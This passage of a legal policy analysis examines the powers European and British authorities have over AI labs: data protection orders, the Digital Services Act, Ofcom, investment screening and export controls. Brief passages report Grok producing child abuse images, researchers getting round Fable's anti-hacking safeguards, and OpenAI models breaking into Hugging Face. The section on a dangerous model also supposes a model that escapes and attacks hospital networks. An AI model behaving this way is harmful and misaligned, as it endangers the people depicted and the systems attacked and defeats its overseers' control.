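Even when there is a lead authority, Article 66 of the GDPR allows any other authority concerned to act at once in exceptional circumstances if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Its measures apply only in its own country and last three months at most, and it must immediately explain them to the other authorities, the Board and the Commission. If it wants permanent measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board takes by simple majority within two weeks.

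The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023 because OpenAI had no lead authority then, but it would need the article to block ChatGPT today. Norway, which applies the GDPR without belonging to the EU, used the Article 66 procedure against Meta in 2023. In July its authority banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to target advertisements at them without their consent, and soon fined the company one million kroner a day. In October the Board told the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

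A lead authority can also go to court. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to restrict how X, Musk's social network, used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and made the commitment permanent in September. The case affected a frontier model's training data, which the AI Act gives the European Commission no clear power to control.

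The harshest possible order is to erase the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that an authority could order this, or erasure of the data, if a lab trained the model on unlawfully processed data. Lab P keeps its only copy of the weights in Paris, so it could lose the whole model if the French authority, the CNIL, gave such an order. A court would ask whether retraining or filtering would have been enough, and the CNIL would struggle to show that it wasn't for a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros. Lab L's British operations come under the UK's own version of the GDPR. The Information Commissioner, who enforces it, can issue an urgent notice that requires compliance after 24 hours.

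### DeepSeek, a company with no office in Italy

The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

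Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) is based on the same article as the ChatGPT order. The authority found that Italians could still reach DeepSeek's website and that registered users could log in, so the companies were offering a service in Italy. It objected that they stored data in China, published their privacy policy only in English and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It warned that disobeying the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty.

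DeepSeek did not close its website to Italians. According to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers to point out that the service was illegal. It did not ask them to block the service, because no Italian law allowed it to. Providers must block pirated football and illegal gambling sites, but Parliament had passed no similar law for data protection. The association was willing to talk, but its members did not block the service.

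In May 2025 the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps in Germany or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The companies must review content reported this way, but they decide whether to remove it. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google declined to remove the app, and by August Apple had not replied.

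Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* draws attention to the missing representative. A representative would have given the Garante someone to write to, but no servers to switch off and probably not much money to collect. The Garante issued orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek under the same article, and the difference in results had more to do with how much each company wanted European customers than with whether it had a representative.

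Yet DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian regulator, the competition and consumer authority AGCM, which investigated whether the lab warned users clearly enough that its models make things up. PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026) reports that AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek answered its questions and offered changes. Clearer warnings are easy for a company to add, whereas the Garante had wanted DeepSeek to leave Italy.

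Even if DeepSeek had complied fully, that would have kept only its own service out of Italy. The lab publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can download them and run a model on its own machines without sending any data to China.

### Grok and the European Commission

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to undress them, and the results, many of them showing children, appeared on the platform. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

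The Commission's power over X came from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission supervises these platforms itself. In September 2025 it sent X questions about antisemitic output from Grok, according to PPC Land. On 8 January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* describes this as an extension of an earlier order.

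The European Commission then opened formal proceedings on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform and sent the Commission the special report that the law requires for such a change, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X had already announced limits on editing pictures of real people. An official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

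Opening proceedings gave the Commission stronger powers. Under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, it can order interim measures if it has a prima facie case and the matter is urgent because users could suffer serious damage. It might, for instance, order X to disable Grok's image tools until the case ends. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such an order up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's limit, and add penalties for each day of delay. It can also inspect a platform's premises and copy its records. If the company resists, the member state must help, with the police if necessary.

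The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments", according to the press release that IT-Online reproduces. Such a threat can be useful without an order, because a platform that wants to avoid one will offer changes. But the platform can also do just enough to make the matter look less urgent.

Blocking X altogether would be a last resort. If a serious infringement persisted and amounted to a crime that threatened people's lives or safety, the Commission could ask the Irish regulator to seek a court order in Ireland, where X has its EU seat. The order would restrict access for four weeks, and the court could extend it.

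On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission's case opened, Vergnolle still treated it as undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that X had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or so closely tied to it that X must assess both together. If the Commission agrees, it can make a platform change a model built into its service. A lab whose chatbot has no connection with a large platform would still be outside these rules, unless the chatbot itself grows large enough, as ChatGPT has. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* reports. The designation exposes OpenAI directly to the duties on risk and to interim measures.

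### Ofcom and orders to block a service

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, acted before the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that British users will encounter illegal content, prevent them from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content quickly once the platform knows about it.

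Ofcom can demand information, order a company to change its systems and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Before making a final decision, it must issue a provisional one and consider the company's reply. The company can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

If a company continues to disobey, Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order against other businesses. A service restriction order makes payment companies or advertisers stop dealing with the platform. An access restriction order makes internet providers or app stores block it, and Ofcom must show that cutting off the money would not be enough. A court can make interim versions of both before Ofcom has finished investigating, if a breach is likely and the harm is too serious to wait. The Garante lacked this power to get orders against other businesses when it acted against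 DeepSeek. The power works on companies with no office or assets in Britain.

In mid-January X announced restrictions on Grok's editing of pictures of real people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. Ofcom had not asked a court for any order, so the threat of a block, public anger and the other investigations probably all contributed to X's decision.

Ofcom's main difficulty was the scope of the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with one another, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. The Act clearly covered X, but it was less clear that it covered Grok's separate app, because a user who chats privately with a model shares nothing with anyone else. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. In February the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.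 That month the Information Commissioner, who was not limited by the Act's scope, opened investigations of both X and xAI, because undressing a real person in a picture involves personal data wherever it happens.

### The search in Paris

French prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025, at first over its recommendation algorithms. They widened the inquiry after Grok produced statements denying the Holocaust, and again after the sexual images. On 3 February 2026 investigators from the prosecutor's cybercrime section and the gendarmerie searched X's offices in Paris, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. The prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April, though such a summons can't compel anyone who stays in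 America.

By March the prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the scandal to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. A regulator checking a risk assessment would have little reason to investigate that suspicion, but prosecutors can widen an investigation to different kinds of offences as they find evidence.

In a preliminary inquiry like this one, French police normally need the occupier's written consent to search. If the suspected offence carries at least three years in prison, a judge can authorise a search without it. Officers may then examine any computer on the premises and any other system they can reach through it. If the data are abroad, the officers must respect France's international agreements. They may copy or seize whatever helps to establish the truth. Anyone who knows the password to an encrypted file used to commit a crime and refuses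 to hand it over risks prison.

A criminal search therefore lets investigators take a copy of the weights by force, which the AI Act does not. If they suspected that Lab P had trained a model on child abuse images, they could enter its data centre in Paris and leave with the only copy. British police could do much the same at Lab L with a magistrate's warrant, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed a serious offence and that the evidence was there. They could also demand files stored elsewhere that Lab L's staff can open from the London office.

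The police would hold those weights as evidence. Criminal procedure doesn't entitle a ministry to run the model or give it to another company, and the owner can ask for its property back. Under French law, a company that has not been prosecuted within six months of a search can also ask a judge to annul the search. That remedy comes months too late to keep a lab working if its servers have been seized.

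### How fast each authority moved

| Case | Start | First major step | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Garante | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | Stop order, 30 March | OpenAI blocked Italian users; service back on 28 April |
| DeepSeek, Garante | Questions to the company, 28 January 2025 | Stop order, 30 January | App gone from Italian stores, website still open |
| Grok, Ofcom | First contact with X, 5 January 2026 | Investigation opened, 12 January | X restricted image editing within days |
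| Grok, Commission | Order to keep documents, 8 January 2026 | Proceedings opened, 26 January | Case undecided on 3 December |
| Grok, Paris prosecutors | Inquiry widened to the images, January 2026 | Search, 3 February | Musk summoned for April |

The Garante was fastest because it could issue a stop order before investigating. Ofcom and the Commission also have urgent powers, but Ofcom must persuade a court, and the Commission needs a case strong enough to withstand a legal challenge. Final decisions are slow everywhere. The Garante took 19 months to go from blocking ChatGPT to issuing a fine, which was overturned 16 months later.

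Politics also affects how quickly regulators act. Vergnolle notes that the American administration is pressing Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less. She wonders what regulators will achieve in harder cases if they can't get results over images that are illegal in every member state.

### A dangerous model that breaks none of these laws

Suppose Lab P discovers during training that its new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital computer systems. The lab has no plans to release the model, and nobody has misused it. The French government wants the training run stopped.

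The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act give no power over Lab P here, because the model has no users and has spread no content. Nearly every large training set contains personal data, so the CNIL could look for a breach of data protection law and order Lab P to stop processing. But the CNIL would have to be acting to protect the people whose data was used. French administrative courts annul decisions that an authority takes for a purpose other than the one the law gave it, so they could annul an order that was really about hospitals. Lab P could also remove the personal data and carry on. And if nobody can extract personal data from the finished model, the European Data Protection Board accepts that the GDPR may not apply to the model.

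Authorities can use criminal law powers only when they suspect an offence, and building a powerful model is not an offence. French law punishes making or holding hacking tools without a legitimate reason, but a lab that studies its own model's abilities in order to make it safer clearly has one.

If the model got out and broke into a hospital's network, prosecutors could open an inquiry the same day, but they might still fail to convict anyone. In France, breaking into a computer system is a crime only if done knowingly, and when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company had meant to keep them offline. It is an open question whether a lab's staff can be guilty of an intrusion that none of them ordered. Police could search the data centre long before a court answered that question, because a search requires only reasonable suspicion of an offence.

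## Power over who owns a lab: the sale of DeepMind under today's rules

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The London startup had about 75 employees, hardly any revenue and a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games. British ministers had almost no legal way to stop the sale because DeepMind was far too small. They could intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but normally only if the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some market.

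Ministers now have a much stronger law, the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022. It lets a minister review, change, block or unwind a purchase that may endanger national security, however small the company. If Google were buying DeepMind today, the government could decide whether the sale went ahead and on what terms. But the power applies only to a purchase or transfer, and Google bought DeepMind years ago.

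### Would Google have to notify the sale?

Buyers must notify the government in advance if the target works in one of 17 sensitive areas in the UK, including AI. The duty applies when the buyer's share of the company's stock or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%, or when the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block company resolutions. Google bought all of DeepMind, so the sale would meet the ownership test.

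The DeepMind of 2014 would less clearly fall within the AI area. The definition that took effect in 2022 covers companies that develop AI to identify or track objects, people or events, or for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. A program that learns to hit a ball on a screen tracks an object in a sense, but it is not really surveillance technology.

Google would surely notify the government anyway. If a buyer completes a notifiable purchase without approval, the purchase is void and the buyer commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can instead impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of the buyer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 5% would be more than €15 billion. The Act counts the turnover of businesses the buyer owns but does not mention that of its parent company, so the limit might be much lower if a small subsidiary made the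 purchase.

The government plans to rewrite the definition of AI in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. In July 2025 it proposed to cover companies that create AI or improve its capabilities, and to exclude those that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. Some of the 25 respondents on AI thought this was still too broad, and some wanted a threshold based on computing power. In its March 2026 response to the consultation, the government agreed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude routine modification and testing, but it did not promise a computing threshold.

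This wording would clearly cover DeepMind. But the change needs new regulations, which the government had not yet made in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank.

### From notification to a final order

Once the government accepts Google's notice, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. A minister makes the decision. In March 2026, that minister was Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. To call in a deal, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security.

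The review lasts up to 30 working days, and the minister can add 45 more. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement, but time spent waiting for information the government has formally demanded doesn't count towards the limit. Including the 30 working days allowed for initial screening, a difficult case can take 105 working days, or about five months, even without such waits or further extensions.

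During the review, the minister can make an interim order to stop the companies from acting before the decision. The order might forbid Google to copy DeepMind's code or move its researchers to California, and might appoint someone to supervise the lab. It can cover conduct abroad by British companies and by anyone who does business in the UK, including Google.

To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied that the deal probably creates a risk, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can block the purchase or allow it on conditions. In 2025, according to RUSI, ministers let a company buy Oxford NanoScience, a maker of scientific equipment, on condition that it continued to manufacture and supply from the UK. A minister could similarly require Google to keep a research team and a working copy of each model in London.

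Conditions are much more common than bans. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and issued 60 call-in notices, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It made nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal completely. Buyers from allied countries are reviewed too, and RUSI reports that 23% of the call-ins involved acquirers associated with the United States. Still, blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind would have been a remarkable step against Britain's closest ally.

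In 2014 DeepMind's founders reportedly got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The government could not enforce that promise because it was not a party to it. Today a minister could put similar terms into a final order, as long as they reduced a security risk created by the purchase. Breaching the order would be a crime, and the minister could also impose a daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

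Google could ask the High Court for judicial review, normally within 28 days. The court would examine whether the minister had acted lawfully, but would be reluctant to replace the minister's view of national security with its own. Ministers can also undo a completed purchase. LetterOne, an investment group part-owned by sanctioned Russian businessmen, bought the British broadband company Upp in January 2021. The government ordered it to sell nearly two years later, in December 2022, and LetterOne lost its High Court challenge in 2024.

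### Source code, know-how and model weights

The Act also covers purchases of assets, which matters for a lab whose most valuable property is a file. The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was for an asset. The University of Manchester had agreed to license Beijing Infinite Vision Technology to develop, manufacture and sell products using the university's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology, which lets a camera sensor process images on the chip. *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), from BEIS, the business ministry then in charge, says the reason was that the technology had military as well as civilian uses. The order took effect on 20 July 2022.

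The parties notified the government of this licence voluntarily, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022), because the duty to notify covers purchases of companies and not of assets. Six months later the minister amended the order. BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) explains that the amendment clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees and let the university share the technology in some circumstances with the minister's consent. So an order about an asset can continue to restrict what an institution does with it after the original deal has failed.

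The Act doesn't mention model weights, but it almost certainly covers them. It applies to "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value", and its examples include source code, algorithms and software. It would cover even weights stored on a server abroad, if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or to supply customers there.

Whether anyone has gained control of the weights is harder to settle. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct its use. The minister could therefore call in a licence of Lab L's weights to a company in Beijing, but not a theft of the weights by hackers, because a thief acquires no right.

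Sending a copy of the weights to Lab L's American parent is a borderline case. If the group's contracts already let the parent use the weights however it likes, the copy gives it no new right. If Lab L owned the weights and were licensing them to the parent for the first time, the minister would have a good argument for calling in the licence.

The Act is poorly suited to cases where a lab publishes its weights for anyone to download. A company that downloads them under an open licence acquires a right to use them, but the minister has to send the call-in notice to the acquirer, and there might be thousands of acquirers, most of them unknown in advance. The minister might call in one known company's planned use and then try to stop publication with an interim order, but a court could well find this a misuse of a law about acquisitions.

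The minister may act too late even on an ordinary licence, because a foreign company can copy a set of weights in hours. The minister can call in a completed deal for review up to five years later, but no more than six months after learning of it. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer should have notified the deal and did not. The minister could order the company to delete its copy, but would have little chance of confirming that it had.

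A buyer may not need to buy a lab to get its researchers and models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI startup, and paid for a licence to its models. Britain's competition authority treated this as a merger and cleared it. If Google did the same with a London lab today, the licence would be an asset deal, which Google would not have to notify to the government. Hiring the researchers would not, by itself, be a deal that the minister could call in for review.

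### A lab already in foreign hands

The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) exempts purchases completed before 12 November 2020. The minister therefore cannot call in the 2014 sale, however important DeepMind has since become. More generally, without an acquisition, the minister cannot call in a lab because it has become dangerous or its owner less trustworthy.

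| What happens to Lab L | Can the minister call it in? | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company buys its American parent | Yes, as an indirect purchase of Lab L | Yes |
| An investor takes 20% of its shares and a board seat | Yes, if this gives the investor material influence over policy | No |
| The parent moves its shares from one subsidiary to another | Yes | Yes, under the current rules |
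| The parent puts a manager in California in charge | No | No |
| Washington orders the parent to cut off British users | No | No |
| It trains a model that can attack hospital networks | No | No |

The third row might seem to give the government another chance to intervene. The UK government's *National Security and Investment* (2022) confirms that an internal reorganisation can count as an acquisition even when the ultimate owner stays the same. BCLP's *BEIS issues anticipated National Security and Investment Act market guidance notes* gives the example of a parent that transfers a subsidiary from one wholly owned company to another. Inserting a new holding company above a British AI developer may also require notice, according to PLC Magazine (2025).

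Such a reorganisation gives the minister a new deal to review, but the minister can act only on a risk that comes from the reorganisation itself, not on foreign ownership in general. According to government guidance quoted by Mishcon de Reya, reorganisations create such a risk only in "rare cases". If Alphabet moved DeepMind's shares from one American company to another, a minister would struggle to explain what new danger this created, and an order to sell DeepMind would very probably fail in court. A minister could more easily stop a transfer to a subsidiary in a hostile country.

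Google's shift of AI leadership to California in 2026 may not have given the minister even this much power, because a change of management can move real control over a lab without anyone acquiring shares or rights to assets.

Businesses have long complained about having to notify the government of internal reorganisations. Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* points out that the March 2026 response did not address this. In July, however, the Cabinet Office announced that it intended to exempt internal reorganisations from compulsory notification. Unless the government also changes the separate call-in power, the minister could still review a reorganisation but would have to find out about it some other way.

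New labs are more exposed to the Act than old ones because they keep needing outside money. Each time a London startup sells a large stake to a foreign investor, the minister has a new decision to make, while a subsidiary funded by its parent can operate for decades without needing one.

### A foreign bid for Mistral

In France, the minister for the economy decides on foreign investments under the Monetary and Financial Code. An American company would need the minister's approval before buying Mistral if Mistral carried out a listed sensitive activity. AI research is on the list when the lab intends it for uses such as defence or critical infrastructure. Mistral works with the French armed forces, so it would have difficulty arguing that the list doesn't cover it.

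Any foreign investor, even one from another EU country, needs French approval to take control of such a company. Investors from outside the EU and the European Economic Area also need it to pass 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Samsung could therefore lead Mistral's latest funding round without French approval, provided that it and any investors acting with it stayed at or below 25%. A purely French buyer needs no approval, whereas the British Act applies to British buyers too.

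The minister has 30 working days to answer and can take another 45 for a closer examination. If the minister does not reply in time, the silence legally counts as a refusal, which gives the bidder a strong reason to negotiate.

French officials use that position to attach conditions to roughly half of the investments they approve under these rules, far more often than British ministers do. The conditions can keep the business running in France, stop know-how from leaving, and change how the company is organised or governed. For Mistral, they might require the acquirer to keep training and unpublished weights in France, go on supplying the armed forces, and bar its own engineers from certain projects. The minister can also make the acquirer sell part of the business to an approved buyer.

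If the investor skips the procedure or breaks a condition, the minister can order it to restore the previous situation. If security is at stake, the minister can suspend the investor's voting rights and appoint a representative inside the company with power to block decisions that threaten national interests. Fines can reach twice the value of the investment. The investor can challenge these measures in the administrative courts.

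France can also use its veto over the sale of a local subsidiary to stop a much larger deal. In 2023 the minister refused to let Flowserve, an American company, acquire the French subsidiaries of Velan, a Canadian valve maker that supplied parts for French nuclear submarines. Flowserve then abandoned its takeover of Velan as a whole.

The French system has the same basic limit as the British one, because it applies only when there is an investment. It is also weaker than the British system when only technology changes hands. A buyer needs approval to take over part of Mistral's business, but probably not to obtain a licence to a model.

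### State shareholdings and special shares

A government that owns part of a lab can influence it even when no sale is under way. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, already holds shares in Mistral. A small stake carries no automatic veto, so whether Bpifrance can stop a sale depends on Mistral's articles and any shareholder agreement. When Sanofi sold control of its consumer medicines business Opella to an American investment firm in 2024, Bpifrance arranged to take about 2% and a seat on the board. The French government separately obtained promises about production and jobs, backed by financial penalties.

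A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder power out of proportion to its price, such as a veto over large shareholdings or the sale of certain assets. Britain has special shares in Rolls-Royce and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, both of which it once owned and privatised. It never owned DeepMind, so it didn't have the same chance to write a special share into the company's articles.

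The French government can turn one of its ordinary shares in a company into a special share by decree, if the country's essential interests require it. But the law appears to limit this to companies in which the state or Bpifrance already had holdings in 2018, and Mistral was founded in 2023. To get a special share in Mistral, the government would have to persuade the company's shareholders or change the law.

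A government can persuade a company more easily when the company needs help. In 2024 Atos, a heavily indebted French technology group, gave the French state a special share in Bull, its subsidiary that makes supercomputers. The state also got the right to buy Bull's most sensitive activities if an outsider passed 10% of the votes without the state's agreement. In 2025 the state agreed to buy the supercomputer business outright. A lab that ran out of money halfway through building a data centre might accept similar terms.

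EU law limits how much discretion a special share can give ministers. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled against the French special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because investors could not tell when the government might use its veto. On the same day it upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies, which let ministers object only for stated reasons and within strict time limits. A special share in Mistral would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it protected assets such as unpublished weights and military contracts than if it let ministers reject any shareholder they disliked.

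### The EU's revised screening rules

A new EU regulation on foreign investment, Regulation 2026/1386, entered into force on 16 July 2026. It replaces rules from 2019 and includes an 18-month transition, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*, so the transition ends in January 2028.

The regulation requires all 27 member states to screen foreign investments in a common minimum list of sectors, including semiconductors, quantum technology, military goods and certain uses of AI (Gao, 2026, *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*). Every member state already had some form of screening, including Cyprus, which started in April. France already screens AI research, so the minimum list will probably change little for Mistral, but it matters more for a lab in a country with narrower rules.

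The rules also cover investments that a foreign company makes through a subsidiary in the EU, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB, stratejik sektörlerdeki yabancı yatırımları sıkı denetimden*. This closes a gap in the 2019 rules. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Hungary could not block the sale of a gravel company to an EU firm with owners outside the Union, partly because a local supply of gravel was not a vital enough interest. A government that blocked the sale of a frontier lab would have a much better argument that a vital interest was at stake.

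The final decision stays with the member state. The European Commission and other governments can exchange information and raise concerns about a bid for Mistral, but France can still approve it. The screening that EU rules require generally excludes new businesses that a foreign company starts from scratch, although member states may choose to screen these too. Gao reports that Germany and the Netherlands are tightening their rules on data centre investments. If an American lab rented an office in Paris and recruited Mistral's researchers one by one, there would normally be no acquisition to screen.

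## Export controls: the American order to Anthropic and whether Europe could issue one

Unlike investment screening, export controls don't require an investment. They apply whenever sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country, even if a company is only sending a file to its parent abroad. In June 2026 the United States used such controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. European governments could use theirs to stop a model's weights from leaving the country, but they would find it harder to stop people abroad from sending prompts to it.

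### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an order from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

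The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that cyber defenders in allied countries lost access too.

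Lutnick gave no reason, but the letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

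On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of trusted organisations and to its own foreign staff. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Commerce had formally imposed only a licensing requirement, but it also obtained these changes in the lab's conduct.

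### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

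It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. An answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. Access is the hardest to fit under export law. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

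Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Skilled engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet American rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

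One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress had already asked whether Commerce had skipped a consultation that the statute requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that orders sent by letter, like this one, do not need the sign-off from other departments that licences do, and that labs now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026).

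### The EU's common list

Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter needs a licence from its national authority to send anything on the common list, Annex I, out of the EU. The list includes software and technology as well as goods, and "export" includes sending software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU or giving them electronic access to it. If the list included model weights, Lab P would need a licence to email them to New York or store them on an American cloud server.

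None of the published summaries of European lists for 2026 mentions model weights or remote access to a model. The common list's latest update, which took effect on 20 November, added chipmaking machines, more types of integrated circuit, materials and aircraft engine technology, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. The nearest existing entry covers software "specially designed" to generate or deliver programs that break into computers. A general-purpose model is not specially designed for that, even if it does it well, but a version that a lab had trained further solely to write attacks might well be.

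The European Commission can amend the list, but for years it added only what international export control groups had agreed. The most important of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. In 2025 the Commission also added items that EU governments supported but those groups had failed to agree on (University of Liège, 2025). It could add model weights the same way if member states wanted it to. This would take time, because the European Parliament and the governments can object to each update before it takes effect. For example, the Commission announced the November 2026 changes in mid-September.

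### A notice about an unlisted item

Article 4 of the Regulation is the closest European equivalent to Lutnick's letter. It lets a national authority tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an item that is not on any control list. The French authorities could send Lab P such a notice the day they learned of a planned transfer.

The conditions are much narrower than those Washington relied on. The item must be intended, or possibly intended, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in illegally exported military goods. Under these conditions, France could stop Lab P from sending weights to a Russian missile designer but could hardly stop a sale to a bank in Toronto.

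The military clause may not apply even to China. The Regulation counts only embargoes that rest on certain formal legal acts, and the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China was a political declaration.

An exporter that knows of one of these uses must report it without waiting for a notice. Ireland, Italy and Sweden also require a licence if the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, while France, Germany and the Netherlands do not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

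### National lists and the ASML licences

Article 9 gives governments more discretion. A government can put an item on a national list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the list can apply to exports to every country outside the EU. The Netherlands has used this power against the wishes of its most valuable company, ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips.

ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already on the common list, and from 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence to ship them to China. Many of ASML's older machines were not on any list. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch trade minister published a national list in June 2023 that covered some of them from 1 September. Later that year the government partly revoked a licence it had already granted, which stopped some deliveries to China. In September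 2024 it added two more models to the national list, and the change took effect one day after publication.

A European minister can quickly impose export controls on a leading company's products without a vote in parliament, and can withdraw permission already given. In February 2024, French ministers similarly added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment to the country's export control list, by an order that took effect on 1 March. They could also add the weights of models above some level of computing power or hacking ability. Lab P could challenge that decision in the administrative courts, which would consider whether it was a proportionate way to protect public security.

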